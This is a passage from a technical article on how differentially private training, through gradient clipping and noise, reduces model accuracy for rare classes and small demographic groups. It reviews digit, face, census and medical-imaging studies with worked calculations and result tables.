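Clipping can even push a model's predictions for a rare class below the true rate. Suppose a model gives every post the same probability of being spam, and each post's gradient is ten times as long as the model's error on it. At a predicted probability of 3%, the 248 ordinary posts each have an error of 0.03 and together pull the prediction down by 7.4. The 8 spam posts each have an error of 0.97 and together pull it up by about the same amount, so without clipping the prediction stays at 3%. Clipping with C = 1 doesn't change the ordinary posts' gradients, but it cuts the spam posts' gradients to about a tenth of their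 length. The upward pull is then only about 0.8, and the prediction falls to about 0.3%, a tenth of the true rate, even before noise is added.

The same tendency appears when there are thousands of classes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit posts by 80,000 users, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The private model clipped and added noise to each user's update instead of each example's gradient. Its accuracy was about 18%, the same as the non-private model's, but it used fewer different words and tended to predict the most popular ones. Overall accuracy did not reflect this, because popular words account for most of the correct predictions.

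### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The digit results above all date from 2019 and 2020, and much of the doubt about them concerns their settings. To test this, Demelius and colleagues again removed about 90% of the 8s and sampled 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, training length and other settings. With each combination, they trained a non-private model and private models at ε = 5 with three clipping bounds. The private model had the larger accuracy gap between 2 and 8 except under a few settings where the non-private model also performed badly. Tuning the private model for overall accuracy raised that accuracy but did not significantly shrink the gap. Poor tuning may therefore have enlarged the loss in the replication, but the loss occurs even with good tuning.

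Stricter privacy budgets and larger networks widen the disparity, according to *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*. Its experiments used about 600 images of the digit 8, batches of 12,000, and a tuned learning rate and clipping bound. The table gives the results for standard clipping, averaged over ten runs, and the digit with the worst results is almost certainly the 8.

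| ε | Small network: worst digit | Small network: average of all digits | ResNet-18: worst digit | ResNet-18: average of all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 92% | 4% | 87% |
| 2 | 68% | 94% | 47% | 91% |
| 4 | 72% | 95% | 60% | 93% |

ResNet-18 is a widely used image network with about 11 million parameters. At ε = 1 it almost never recognised one digit, while its accuracy on the other nine averaged 96%. This may be partly because more parameters mean a longer noise vector, but the two networks also differ in design.

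In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen kept 3,000 images of every digit except 5 and varied the number of 5s, with ε = 3 throughout. Accuracy on the 5s was 97% with 3,000 images, 96% with 1,000, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. They report no non-private accuracies, so some of the drop could have occurred without privacy. Removing 5s lowers both their number and their share of the data, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

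Their theory, for a simple two-class network, predicts that the part of a class's loss bound that comes from privacy noise is inversely proportional to the class's share of the data. Cutting a class from 3,000 images to 1,000 makes that term 2.8 times as large, but accuracy fell by only one point. Cutting it from 500 to 100 makes the term 4.9 times as large, and accuracy fell by 22 points. Accuracy can fall this unevenly because loss can rise for a while before it changes any predictions. In their simulations, accuracy holds steady as noise increases and then drops sharply. A class can therefore lose little accuracy with a few hundred examples but much more with somewhat fewer.

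The 93% accuracy with 500 images is much higher than the 77% Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found with the same number, despite a stricter privacy budget. This experiment had half as many images of each of the other digits, so if the batch size was again 256, each batch held an average of 4.7 images of the rare digit instead of 2.3. The rare digit was also a 5 rather than an 8, which is the hardest digit for models to classify.

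There is less evidence beyond the digit experiments. *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) fine-tunes a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, on severely imbalanced data. Its intended uses include coding workplace injuries. DP-SGD performed poorly there too. The paper's alternative method degraded far less, but it protects only the specific database used, which is a weaker guarantee than DP-SGD gives. On tabular data with a rare class, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that a neural network trained with DP-SGD did poorly even when they gave the rare class extra weight, although the same network did well without privacy. They used default settings for everything to avoid the uncounted privacy loss from tuning, and the digit experiments suggest that better settings would have recovered part of the lost performance.

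## Minority groups, by share and by number

Differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy on a minority group even when every label is common, because the model has few examples of the patterns particular to that group. Such a group is usually small in both number and share of the sample, and these cause different problems. The number mostly determines whether the model can learn the group's patterns despite the noise added for privacy, while the share determines how strongly everyone else's examples influence the model.

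### The same noise on fewer people

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients publishes the number in each of two groups, adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count. At ε = 1, each count is off by one person on average, which is an error of 1 in 5,000 for a group with half the patients and 1 in 100 for a group with 1% of them. In general, the relative error is about 1/(ε n_g), where n_g is the group's count. For a given ε, it depends on the group's count and not its share, so at ε = 1 a group of 100 has an error of 1 in 100 whether the hospital has 10,000 patients or 10 million.

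Statistics about small groups are less reliable even without privacy noise. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) compares sampling error with privacy noise for a rate, such as the percentage of a group that has diabetes. If the true rate is p and the group has n_g people, the sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n_g) and the privacy noise has a standard deviation of about √2/(ε n_g). For a rate of 50% in a group of 100, the sampling error is 5 points, and the privacy noise is 1.4 points at ε = 1 and 14 points at ε = 0.1. In a group of 10,000, the sampling error is 0.5 points and the noise at ε = 0.1 is 0.14 points. A strict privacy budget can therefore make a small group's rate useless while barely changing a large group's rate.

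A rough calculation extends this to DP-SGD. Suppose clipping shortens each of the group's gradients to length C, and a fraction a of each lies along a direction the group's examples share.

1. Each batch contains about q × n_g of the group's examples, so over T steps they add T × q × n_g × aC along that direction.
2. The noise along the same direction grows to about √T × zC.
3. To meet a given budget, the noise multiplier z has to be about k × q√T/ε, where k depends mainly on δ. The run with ε of about 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues analysed gives a k of about 5.
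4. Dividing the signal by the noise gives a × ε × n_g / k.

The sampling rate, the number of steps and the clipping bound all cancel, so the ratio of signal to noise doesn't depend on them or on the number of people outside the group. It has the same form as for the private count. With a = 1/20, as in the digit example, and ε = 1, the signal is n_g/100 times the noise. The signal would be ten times the noise for the hospital's 1,000 records from group B, and a hundred times the noise for the 10,000 in a representative sample. For a group of 50, the noise would be twice the signal. These figures show only a trend, because the formula for z fails when z is well below 1 and real gradients change direction as the model learns.

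Suleymanov and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why small groups lose accuracy, but they assume that a group's signal grows with √n_g, so a group has to be four times as large to double its margin over the noise. Their version doesn't depend on the group's share either.

For a fixed privacy budget, the bound on the error from privacy noise in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* also depends on a group's count, although it is stated as inversely proportional to the group's share. The bound is also proportional to the noise in each averaged update, which is zC divided by the batch size. When the batch size is written as qN and z as k × q√T/ε, the share and the total N combine into the group's count n_g, and the bound becomes proportional to √T × C/(ε n_g).

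### Competition with the majority

The share matters because each update combines the gradients of both groups. Let G_A and G_B be the summed gradients of groups A and B. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, cite a condition from work on unbalanced data: for full-batch gradient descent with small steps, group B's loss falls only if

1 + cos(θ) × ‖G_A‖/‖G_B‖ > 0

where θ is the angle between the two sums. If the groups need similar changes to the model, the cosine is positive and group A's examples help group B. If they need conflicting changes, the cosine is negative, and a large enough group A will raise group B's loss.

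Early in training, gradients from both groups are about equally long, so the ratio of the sums is roughly the ratio of the counts. In the hospital's biased sample, this ratio is 49, and group B's loss rises if the cosine is below about −0.02. In the representative sample, the ratio is 4, and the loss rises only if the cosine is below −0.25. So in the biased sample, even a slight conflict between the groups' gradients raises group B's loss.

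Without privacy, this setback is often temporary, because group A's gradients shrink as the model fits its examples. Clipping keeps the ratio of the groups' summed gradients near the ratio of their example counts for longer, so the privacy budget may run out before group B catches up. In the bound from *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, the remaining initial error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to a group's share of the data. Other things equal, a group with 2% of the data therefore needs ten times as many steps as one with 20% to reduce this error by the same factor.

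Research on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones, provides some evidence that competition between groups and noise are separate problems. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares generators that model the whole population with generators that model each group separately. Separate models generally reduced the uneven harm, probably because a method could no longer choose a structure that fitted only the majority. Under strict privacy, however, they were less accurate, and they served the minority worse when the groups differed in size. Modeling the groups separately removes the competition, but noise still distorts the smaller group's statistics.

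### The cost of privacy for one group

Xu and colleagues put noise and clipping into one formula for a single batch. Let b_k be the number of examples from group k in the batch, G_k their average gradient, and G̃_k the private estimate of it. With Laplace noise and a budget of ε for the step, the expected error satisfies

E|G̃_k − G_k| ≤ (1/b_k) × C/ε + (1/b_k) × Σ max(0, |g_i| − C)

where the sum runs over the group's gradients g_i. The noise term is smaller for a group with more examples in the batch. In the hospital's batch of 250, with C = 1 and ε = 1, it is 0.2 for the five examples from group B and 0.004 for the 245 from group A.

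The clipping term is the average length that clipping removes from a group's gradients. If gradients are clipped to length 1, and group B's are all 10 long while group A's are all 2 long, the term is 9 for group B and 1 for group A. Adding more examples with equally long gradients would not reduce it. A group's size affects this term only indirectly, because a model that has seen few examples from a group fits them badly, and badly fitted examples produce long gradients. Xu and colleagues therefore treat long gradients as the direct cause of a group's loss, and small group size as one of several reasons for long gradients.

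The formula covers only one training step. Over a whole run, the noise partly cancels, but clipping keeps reducing the same group's influence on the model. The clipping term may also overstate the harm, because a gradient shortened by clipping counts as an error even if its direction is right.

### Faces and tweets in 2019

The best-known evidence about groups of people comes from three experiments by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. In one, a model classified people's sex from images of their faces. Of the 30,000 training images, 500 showed darker-skinned people, split equally between men and women. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was trained for 60 epochs with batches of 256, so each batch held about four darker-skinned faces. Differential privacy reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones.

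The lighter-skinned faces came from Diversity in Faces, a collection of Flickr photographs, and the darker-skinned ones came from UTKFace, another public dataset. The collections may differ in lighting, framing or image quality, so the 500 darker-skinned images could have been unusual in ways unrelated to skin colour. The experiment shows that privacy hurt a small and different set of images, but it cannot separate the effect of the set's size from the effect of its source.

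A larger problem with the tweet experiment is that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the task easier, because a private model at ε below 10 had not matched the non-private model after two days of training. With 90% probability, they added to each tweet a special emoji that depended on the tweet's sentiment and dialect. A model could then classify most tweets by learning four emojis, two of which appeared only in African-American English tweets, about 450 each. Private models at ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99 classified Standard American English almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy on African-American English than the non-private model did. This is good evidence that private training can keep a model from learning a rare marker, since the majority's tweets could not teach the model what the minority's emojis meant, but it is much weaker evidence about dialect.

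In the third experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov drew 60,000 faces at random from Diversity in Faces, without altering the balance of the groups. They trained models to predict age and measured accuracy for 72 combinations of age, sex and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate for the smaller groups, and the groups for which the non-private model was least accurate lost the most accuracy. This second finding is probably real, because random error in the test results would tend to produce the opposite pattern. A group that scores low in the non-private model by chance will usually appear to lose less under privacy.

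But age was also the label, so some of the 72 groups were small because their age class was rare. The result therefore mixes the effect of rare labels with that of small demographic groups. The same is true of the recent finding by Suleymanov and colleagues that accuracy for some underrepresented groups falls almost to chance at ε = 8, because they define each group by a protected attribute and a true label together. In their synthetic dataset of 2,500 records, a fifth belong to the smaller demographic group and a tenth of those, about 50 records, have the negative label. A model that stops predicting the negative label gets all of them wrong.

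### Men in a sample of women

Farrand and Singh (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, trained a ResNet-18, again pretrained on ImageNet, to detect smiles in 30,000 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They varied the share of images showing men from 30% to 20%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, or from 9,000 images down to 30. Half of the images in every version showed a smile. The table gives their privacy levels and the overall accuracy when 10% of the images showed men.

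| Noise multiplier | ε | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | None | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 16.2 | 87.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.98 | 85.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 71.1% |

In their introduction, Farrand and Singh stress that privacy does harm well before a group becomes tiny. When men made up 30% of the training data, privacy added 5.1 points to the accuracy gap between women and men at ε = 16.2 and 5.2 points at ε = 4.98. When men made up 0.1%, it added 19 and 52 points. In their results section, Farrand and Singh instead emphasize that the imbalance had little effect on the gap until men fell to 0.1%.

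Both statements can be true. If privacy adds about 5 points whether there are 9,000 men or 300, something other than the small number of men probably causes those 5 points. Men's smiles may be harder to detect, or the men in the sample may smile less often than the women, since Farrand and Singh balanced smiling across the whole sample but not necessarily within each sex. They also conclude that even slight imbalance can cause harm, but their data can't establish this because they didn't train on equal numbers of men and women.

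The rough calculation above predicts a similar plateau and collapse. Each batch had 32 images, so with 30 men in the sample, a man appears in only about one batch in 32. At z = 0.7, and if a twentieth of each clipped gradient lies in a shared direction, the accumulated signal from 30 men is about half the noise. For 300 men it is about 5 times the noise, and for 9,000 about 160 times. The twentieth is an illustrative value, so the exact location of the collapse proves little. Competition was probably mild here as well, since men's and women's smiles look much alike and the model would learn most of what it needs for men from the images of women.

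Among the private models, the one with the strictest privacy (ε = 1.15) often had the smallest gap. It came closest to the non-private gap at every share of men except 0.1%, and in a separate test of clipping bounds with 30% men, it had the smallest gap of the private models, 4.24 points. But its overall accuracy was far lower, on a task where guessing scores 50%. Farrand and Singh suggest that under heavy noise, the model learns about equally little from every example.

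All these samples had 30,000 images, so the men's share and count fell together. The experiment can't show which of them caused the collapse.

### Census data, where the majority can lose more

Experiments on census data raise doubts about whether differential privacy mainly harms minorities. Xu and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature, to predict income from the Adult dataset and a Dutch census, without sex as an input. They then changed the balance of men and women in each dataset. The privacy budgets ranged from ε = 2.66 to ε = 3.99.

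| Sample | Men | Women | Accuracy men lost to privacy | Accuracy women lost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Adult, balanced | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 points | 24.0 points |

In the original Adult data, men were two thirds of the sample and lost more than twice as much accuracy as women. The private model was 68.7% accurate for men and 88.4% for women, almost exactly the percentage of each group that earns $50,000 or less. It therefore did no better than a model that predicts a low income for everyone. Men lost more accuracy because more of them have high incomes, which such a model always gets wrong. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to men's larger gradients, which clipping shortened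 more.

Xu and colleagues also used the same training settings for the private and non-private models, which may have enlarged these losses. Demelius and colleagues cite de Oliveira and colleagues, who inferred that disparities arise mainly when researchers reuse non-private settings without further tuning.

The Dutch data give the best evidence that a group's share of the training data matters apart from its size. Removing two thirds of the women left the number of men almost unchanged, yet the men's loss fell from 15.3 points to 8.6. The noise can explain only part of this drop. The smaller sample had a looser privacy budget, and by the rough calculation the men's signal-to-noise ratio improved by about a quarter. The rest probably came from the men's larger share, which rose from half of each batch to three quarters and let the model's single set of weights fit them better.

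Women lost far more accuracy than before, although 10,000 of them remained in the training data. The private model was about 47% accurate for women, below the 50% expected from guessing. Noise alone tends to push a model towards guessing, so this result suggests that the model used a rule that suited men to make predictions for women. A larger network could have learned partly separate rules for each sex, and might have shown a smaller effect.

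### Patients

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained private models on real patient data, using 21,877 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records, and 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For predicting death in intensive care, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.82 without privacy to 0.60 at ε = 3.54, where 0.5 is chance. The X-ray model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84.

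Suriyakumar and colleagues compared Black and white patients in MIMIC-III and men and women in the X-rays, using gaps in AUC, positive predictions, recall and specificity. Privacy barely changed any of these gaps. They attribute this to the severe loss of accuracy, so the stable gaps are not good news for minority patients.

Suriyakumar and colleagues then looked for harm using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's loss on a given test patient. Black patients were the most helpful group for predictions about other Black patients when the model was trained without privacy, but white patients were the most helpful under strict privacy. The researchers conclude that privacy gives majority groups unfair influence.

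The averages do not clearly support this claim. With strict privacy, the average influence on Black test patients was 0.12 from Black training patients and −0.40 from white ones, where positive means helpful. By that measure, Black patients were still the more helpful group. The standard deviations were 1.45 and 4.10, more than ten times the size of the averages. The influence method applied only to the logistic regression.

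They attribute the shift to group privacy, the weaker protection that DP gives to several records at once. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* rejects this kind of explanation because the guarantee weakens exponentially with group size. At ε = 3.54, the guarantee places almost no limit on the influence of hundreds of Black patients. Clipping is a simpler explanation. It caps every patient's influence at the same level, so a group's influence depends more closely on how many patients it has.

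The X-ray result also reflects how models were trained in 2020 more than the effect of privacy in general. The AUC was already 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, where the noise was small and the formal guarantee was meaningless. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on the same NIH collection with ε of at most 1. The private model reached an AUC of 0.59 when pretrained on ordinary photographs and 0.74 when pretrained on other chest X-rays, compared with 0.79 without privacy. These averages cover five findings and the earlier study's cover fourteen, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

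Across five datasets and 591,884 X-rays, the private models pretrained on chest X-rays also performed best for the worst-served group, with groups defined by sex and age. The count argument suggests that this is because a network that already recognizes the signs of disease has less to learn from the few patients in a small group, so losing their signal to the noise matters less. A higher score for the worst-served group doesn't by itself show that privacy added less to the gap. Pretraining also used real patients' X-rays without privacy, and protecting those patients too lowered the AUC of the final private models by about 5 points.

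Studies like this are still uncommon in medicine. The 2025 review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists the studies that assess fairness, most of which compare patients by age and sex. It recommends that researchers report results for each group at several privacy levels.

### Groups that choose stricter privacy

A group can be underrepresented in training even when the sample contains many of its members. Tian and colleagues study individualized differential privacy, in which each person sets their own privacy budget. People with a stigmatized illness, for example, may want stronger protection than others.

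In 2024, Boenisch and colleagues proposed two ways to give more cautious people stronger privacy. One samples their records into batches less often, and the other uses a smaller clipping bound for their gradients. Both reduce the group's influence on the model. The group's maximum influence per step is proportional to its sampling rate times its number of records times its clipping bound, while the noise is the same for everyone.

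In Rényi differential privacy, a common way of tracking the privacy budget, a person's privacy loss is proportional to the square of their sampling rate. Suppose a hospital trains a model on data from 1,000 healthy people and 1,000 people with an illness, and the ill people choose a budget a quarter as large. The algorithm then samples them half as often, so the hospital's balanced dataset in effect becomes an unbalanced one with only 500 ill people.

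Tian and colleagues prove a version of the competition condition for this case, with each group's count multiplied by its sampling rate and clipping bound. If the condition holds, a small enough learning rate guarantees that both groups' expected losses fall at that step. If it fails, the more cautious group's loss may rise. The condition is harder to meet than the one for ordinary training, because the left-hand side must exceed a positive, problem-dependent number instead of zero.

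They tested this on image datasets by assigning different classes to owners with different privacy budgets, so the groups were classes of images, not people. On handwritten digits, the early setback for the more private classes came about a quarter of the way through training. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs in ten classes, the budget ran out before the setback ended.

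## The size of the whole dataset

Collecting more data generally improves a private model's overall accuracy, because each person affects the result less, so less noise can hide them. The effect on the gap between groups depends on who the extra people are and how confidently the model already classifies each group.

### One record among many

The effect of size is easiest to calculate for output perturbation, a method that trains a model without privacy and then adds noise to its final parameters. Suppose training minimises the average loss plus λ/2 times the squared length of the parameter vector, a regularisation term that discourages large parameters. If no example's gradient is longer than 1, the sensitivity, which is the furthest that replacing one of the n records can move the best parameters, is at most 2/(nλ). *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*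 (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result.

1. Replacing a record swaps one gradient for another in an average of n, so the average gradient at any point changes by at most 2/n.
2. At the new best parameters the new average gradient is zero, so the old one is at most 2/n long there.
3. Regularisation makes the old objective curve upwards by at least λ in every direction, so at distance d from its lowest point its gradient is at least λd long. Since λd is at most 2/n, d is at most 2/(nλ).

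With the hospital's 50,000 records and λ = 0.01, the sensitivity is 0.004. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.024. With 500,000 records, the standard deviation would be about 0.0024.

The noise falls this fast only if λ stays fixed. By default, the machine-learning library scikit-learn uses the equivalent of λ = 1/n for logistic regression, which makes the sensitivity 2 for a dataset of any size. A larger λ reduces the noise but pulls every parameter towards zero, which can make even the non-private model less accurate.

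### A limit on how far privacy can move a gap

Mangold and colleagues use this sensitivity to bound how much privacy can change a model's fairness. Their argument relies on the confidence margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. For a patient scored 2.0 for "ill" and 0.5 for "healthy", the margin is 1.5 if the patient is ill and −1.5 if not.

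Moving the parameters by a distance d changes a patient's margin by at most L × d. For a linear model, L is twice the length of the patient's feature vector. The prediction can change only if |margin| is at most L × d. The share of a group whose predictions could change is therefore at most d times the group's average of L/|margin|.

Suppose L is 1 for everyone. If every margin in group A is 2, the group's average of L divided by the margin is 0.5. If half of group B's margins are 2 and half are 0.1, its average is 5.25. If the parameters move by 0.02, the bound on the change in accuracy is 1 percentage point for group A and 10.5 for group B. No prediction would actually change, because every margin is larger than 0.02. In their experiments, Mangold and colleagues use a tighter bound that ignores people whose margins are too large for their predictions to change.

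The distance d is at most the length of the noise vector, so it also has a limit. Combining the two gives, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

|F_k(private) − F_k(non-private)| ≤ χ_k × Λ × √(32 p ln(1.25/δ) ln(2/ζ)) / (μnε)

Here F_k is the fairness score of group k, such as its accuracy minus the overall accuracy, and p is the number of parameters. For accuracy, χ_k is the average of L/|margin| in the group plus the same average over everyone. Λ is the maximum length of any example's gradient, and μ is the minimum curvature, which came from λ above.

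With everything else fixed, doubling n halves the bound and quadrupling p doubles it. The bound grows with the square root of p because each parameter gets its own noise. δ usually shrinks as n grows, so doubling n reduces the bound by slightly less than half.

The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and neural networks don't have one. The margin argument holds for any two models, but Mangold and colleagues say that tightly bounding the distance between a private and a non-private network is a challenging open problem. If the theorem did apply to ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, the network would need about 500 times as much data as a 40-parameter model to get the same bound, even with equal margins.

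The theorem also bounds only the change in fairness that privacy causes. If a biased sample makes the non-private model unfair, a large n guarantees that the private model will be about equally unfair.

### When the bound is informative

Mangold and colleagues calculated the bound for logistic regression on two datasets, with groups defined by sex. From CelebA they used 39 attributes of each image rather than the image itself. Folktables comes from US census data and has 10 features. The table gives the upper bound, in percentage points, on how much privacy could change each measure at ε = 1. Each bound holds with 99% probability.

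| Dataset | Training records | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Accuracy parity | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 182,339 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| folktables | 1,498,050 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The accuracy parity bound is about 37 times smaller for folktables. Folktables has eight times as many records and a quarter as many features, which accounts for a factor of about 17. Larger margins relative to L probably explain much of the rest.

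For folktables, the bound nearly rules out any harm from privacy. The CelebA bound is much weaker and would allow a change twice as large as the 5 points that privacy added in Farrand and Singh's smile detector when men were 30% of the sample.

At ε = 1, the bound gave meaningful guarantees only above about 100,000 records. Scaling the CelebA result to the hospital's 50,000 records gives a limit of roughly 35 points. At 10,000 records the limit exceeds 100 points, so it rules out nothing. Both experiments set μ to 1, which is very strong regularisation. With a more usual value, the distance part of the bound would be much larger.

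The harm can be small even when the bound on it is loose. Mangold and colleagues trained 100 private models at each dataset size. As the dataset grew, the models' fairness approached that of the non-private model at about the predicted rate, but the differences were much smaller than the bound allowed. The bound became nearly tight when they used the actual distance between the models and a more exact calculation of how the margins change, which someone who has only the private model cannot do.

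Yao and Juarez conclude in their survey that only one condition may be sufficient for privacy to widen a gap, namely a small training set together with groups at very different distances from the decision boundary.

### Exact and approximate fairness

No amount of data guarantees exactly equal error rates under the strictest form of DP. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that in some cases a private model cannot have false positive and false negative rates that are exactly equal across groups, even if the algorithm knows the whole population distribution.

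Their result concerns pure DP, where δ is zero. Intuitively, if an algorithm can produce a model from one dataset, it must also have some chance of producing that model from any other dataset of the same size. Changing k records changes the model's probability by a factor of at most e^(kε), which can be very large but is finite. Some of those datasets may represent populations in which the model's error rates differ between groups. An algorithm that must always be exactly fair can therefore produce only models that are fair on every population, such as one that gives everyone the same prediction.

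*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) objects that pure DP is more restrictive than DP with a positive δ and is rarely used in practice. DP-SGD has a positive δ, so the impossibility result does not directly apply to it.

Cummings and colleagues also prove that a private algorithm can have approximately equal error rates and still be a PAC learner, meaning that with enough examples it has a high probability of coming close to the best available model. They give an efficient algorithm that is private and approximately fair.

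The number of examples needed depends partly on the size of the smallest group with a given label. In the version of the hospital's records where group B came mostly by referral, only 40 of its members are healthy, and group B's false positive rate is estimated from them alone. At a true rate of 50%, the estimate from 40 people has a sampling error of about 8 points, and privacy at ε = 1 adds noise of about 3.5 points. With 2,500 healthy members, these would fall to about 1 point and 0.06 points. Adding records from group A would not reduce either one.

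### Nearly 200,000 chest radiographs

The best-known evidence that a large medical dataset can avoid the problem comes from *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used 193,311 chest radiographs of 45,016 patients from a hospital in Aachen, Germany, where radiologists had labelled every image for eight findings. They pretrained a network of 4.9 million parameters on 210,652 public chest radiographs, then trained it with differential privacy on 153,502 of the Aachen images. They tested it on the remaining Aachen images, with no patient in both sets.

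They trained models at six values of ε from 0.29 to 7.89. The privacy guarantee covers one image, and patients had 4.3 images on average, so a typical patient's protection is weaker than the stated ε. The average AUC over the eight findings fell from 0.897 without privacy to 0.874 at ε = 7.89 and 0.831 at ε = 0.29. The table gives these results by group, with losses calculated before rounding.

| Group | Training images | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 7.89 | AUC at ε = 0.29 | Loss at ε = 0.29 |
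|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,843 | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 | 0.062 |
| Men | 100,659 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 | 0.068 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 | 0.052 |
| 30–59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 | 0.058 |
| 60–69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 | 0.067 |
| 70–79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 | 0.071 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.069 |

Patients under 30 made up 2.8% of the training images and lost the least performance under differential privacy, while those in their seventies were the largest age group and lost the most. Privacy widened the gap between the youngest and oldest groups from 0.035 to 0.052, but in favour of the youngest, which was the smallest group. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that younger patients' radiographs are clearer and easier to read.

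The number of images with a finding did not predict the loss either. At ε = 7.89, congestion lost the most AUC, 0.038, and fluid around the right lung lost the least, 0.016. The study's preprint, *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), lists similar numbers of training images for the two, 13,096 and 12,334. Across the eight findings, the correlation between sample size and loss was 0.06, but with so few findings, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

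Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say their models probably stayed fair because of the data's "large size and/or high quality". Results from one dataset at one size cannot show which of the two mattered, and pretraining is a third possible explanation. Suriyakumar and colleagues' X-ray collection was not much smaller, yet their 2020 model did no better than chance at ε = 0.84, while the Aachen model reached an AUC of 0.850 at ε = 1.06. Dataset size explains little of this difference, though the two studies also used different labels and networks. A direct test would train on random subsets of the Aachen images of increasing size, with the same group shares and pretraining, and track each group's loss.

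The Aachen study also included a model trained to detect pancreatic cancer on a small dataset of 1,625 abdominal CT scans, 975 of them used for training. At ε = 0.29, accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 9.5 points lower than for the others, compared with 0.3 points lower without differential privacy. The gap varied by more than 4 points between training runs, and that quarter had only 79 test patients. The wider gap under privacy is consistent with small datasets being riskier, but the CT model also had no pretraining and a different task.

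Later medical studies have not settled the question. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* reviews 74 studies published up to March 2025, five of which examine fairness. In one of these, on speech disorders, accuracy fell from 99% to 88% at ε = 0.9, and privacy harmed some age groups more than others. In another, chest X-ray models tested on data from other hospitals performed almost as well with privacy as without it. According to the review, strict privacy reduces accuracy more in smaller datasets, but this conclusion comes from comparing studies that also differ in their data, tasks and networks.

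### More of everyone, or more of the majority

Suppose the hospital collects 450,000 more records, either with the same mix as the first 50,000 or all from group A.

To see how each choice affects group B, consider a symptom that occurs only in that group, and a regularised linear model with one weight for it. Training settles where the loss gradient from group B's examples, averaged over all n records, balances the regularisation gradient, so the weight is roughly proportional to group B's share of the records divided by λ. The noise is proportional to 1/(nλ), so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the share times n, which is group B's count. This matches the rough calculation for DP-SGD.

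| | Original sample | Same mix | Group A only | Group B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records added | 0 | 450,000 | 450,000 | 11,250 |
| Group B's count | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 12,250 |
| Group B's share | 2% | 2% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Noise, relative to original | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight on the symptom, relative to original | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, relative to original | 1 | 10 | 1 | 12 |

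More data with the same mix reduces the harm from differential privacy but does not correct the sampling bias. If group B's records come mostly from referrals, adding more records collected the same way will make the private model learn the same error more precisely.

Extra data from group A alone leaves the signal-to-noise ratio for the symptom unchanged and cuts the weight itself to about a tenth, with or without privacy. Competition between the groups also gets worse, because group A now outnumbers group B by 499 to 1, and early in training even a cosine of −0.003 between their gradients would raise group B's loss. The gap that privacy adds could shrink because there is less noise, while the total gap grows because the non-private model has become worse for group B. A hospital that tracked only the added gap would then wrongly conclude that its new data had helped.

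Group A's records help with what the two groups have in common, such as the general appearance of a healthy lung. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that pretraining on other patients' radiographs seemed to help underrepresented groups most. But Mangold and colleagues also bound the difference between a model's fairness in the sample and in the population, and one part of that bound shrinks only with the square root of each group's count, so extra majority records don't reduce the minority's part.

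The last column shows an option that requires collecting fewer records. Adding 11,250 records from group B alone would bring its share to the correct 20% and give it more examples than 450,000 records with the old mix would. The overall noise would fall by only about a fifth, so group A would gain little.

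## Input norms, gradient norms and clipping

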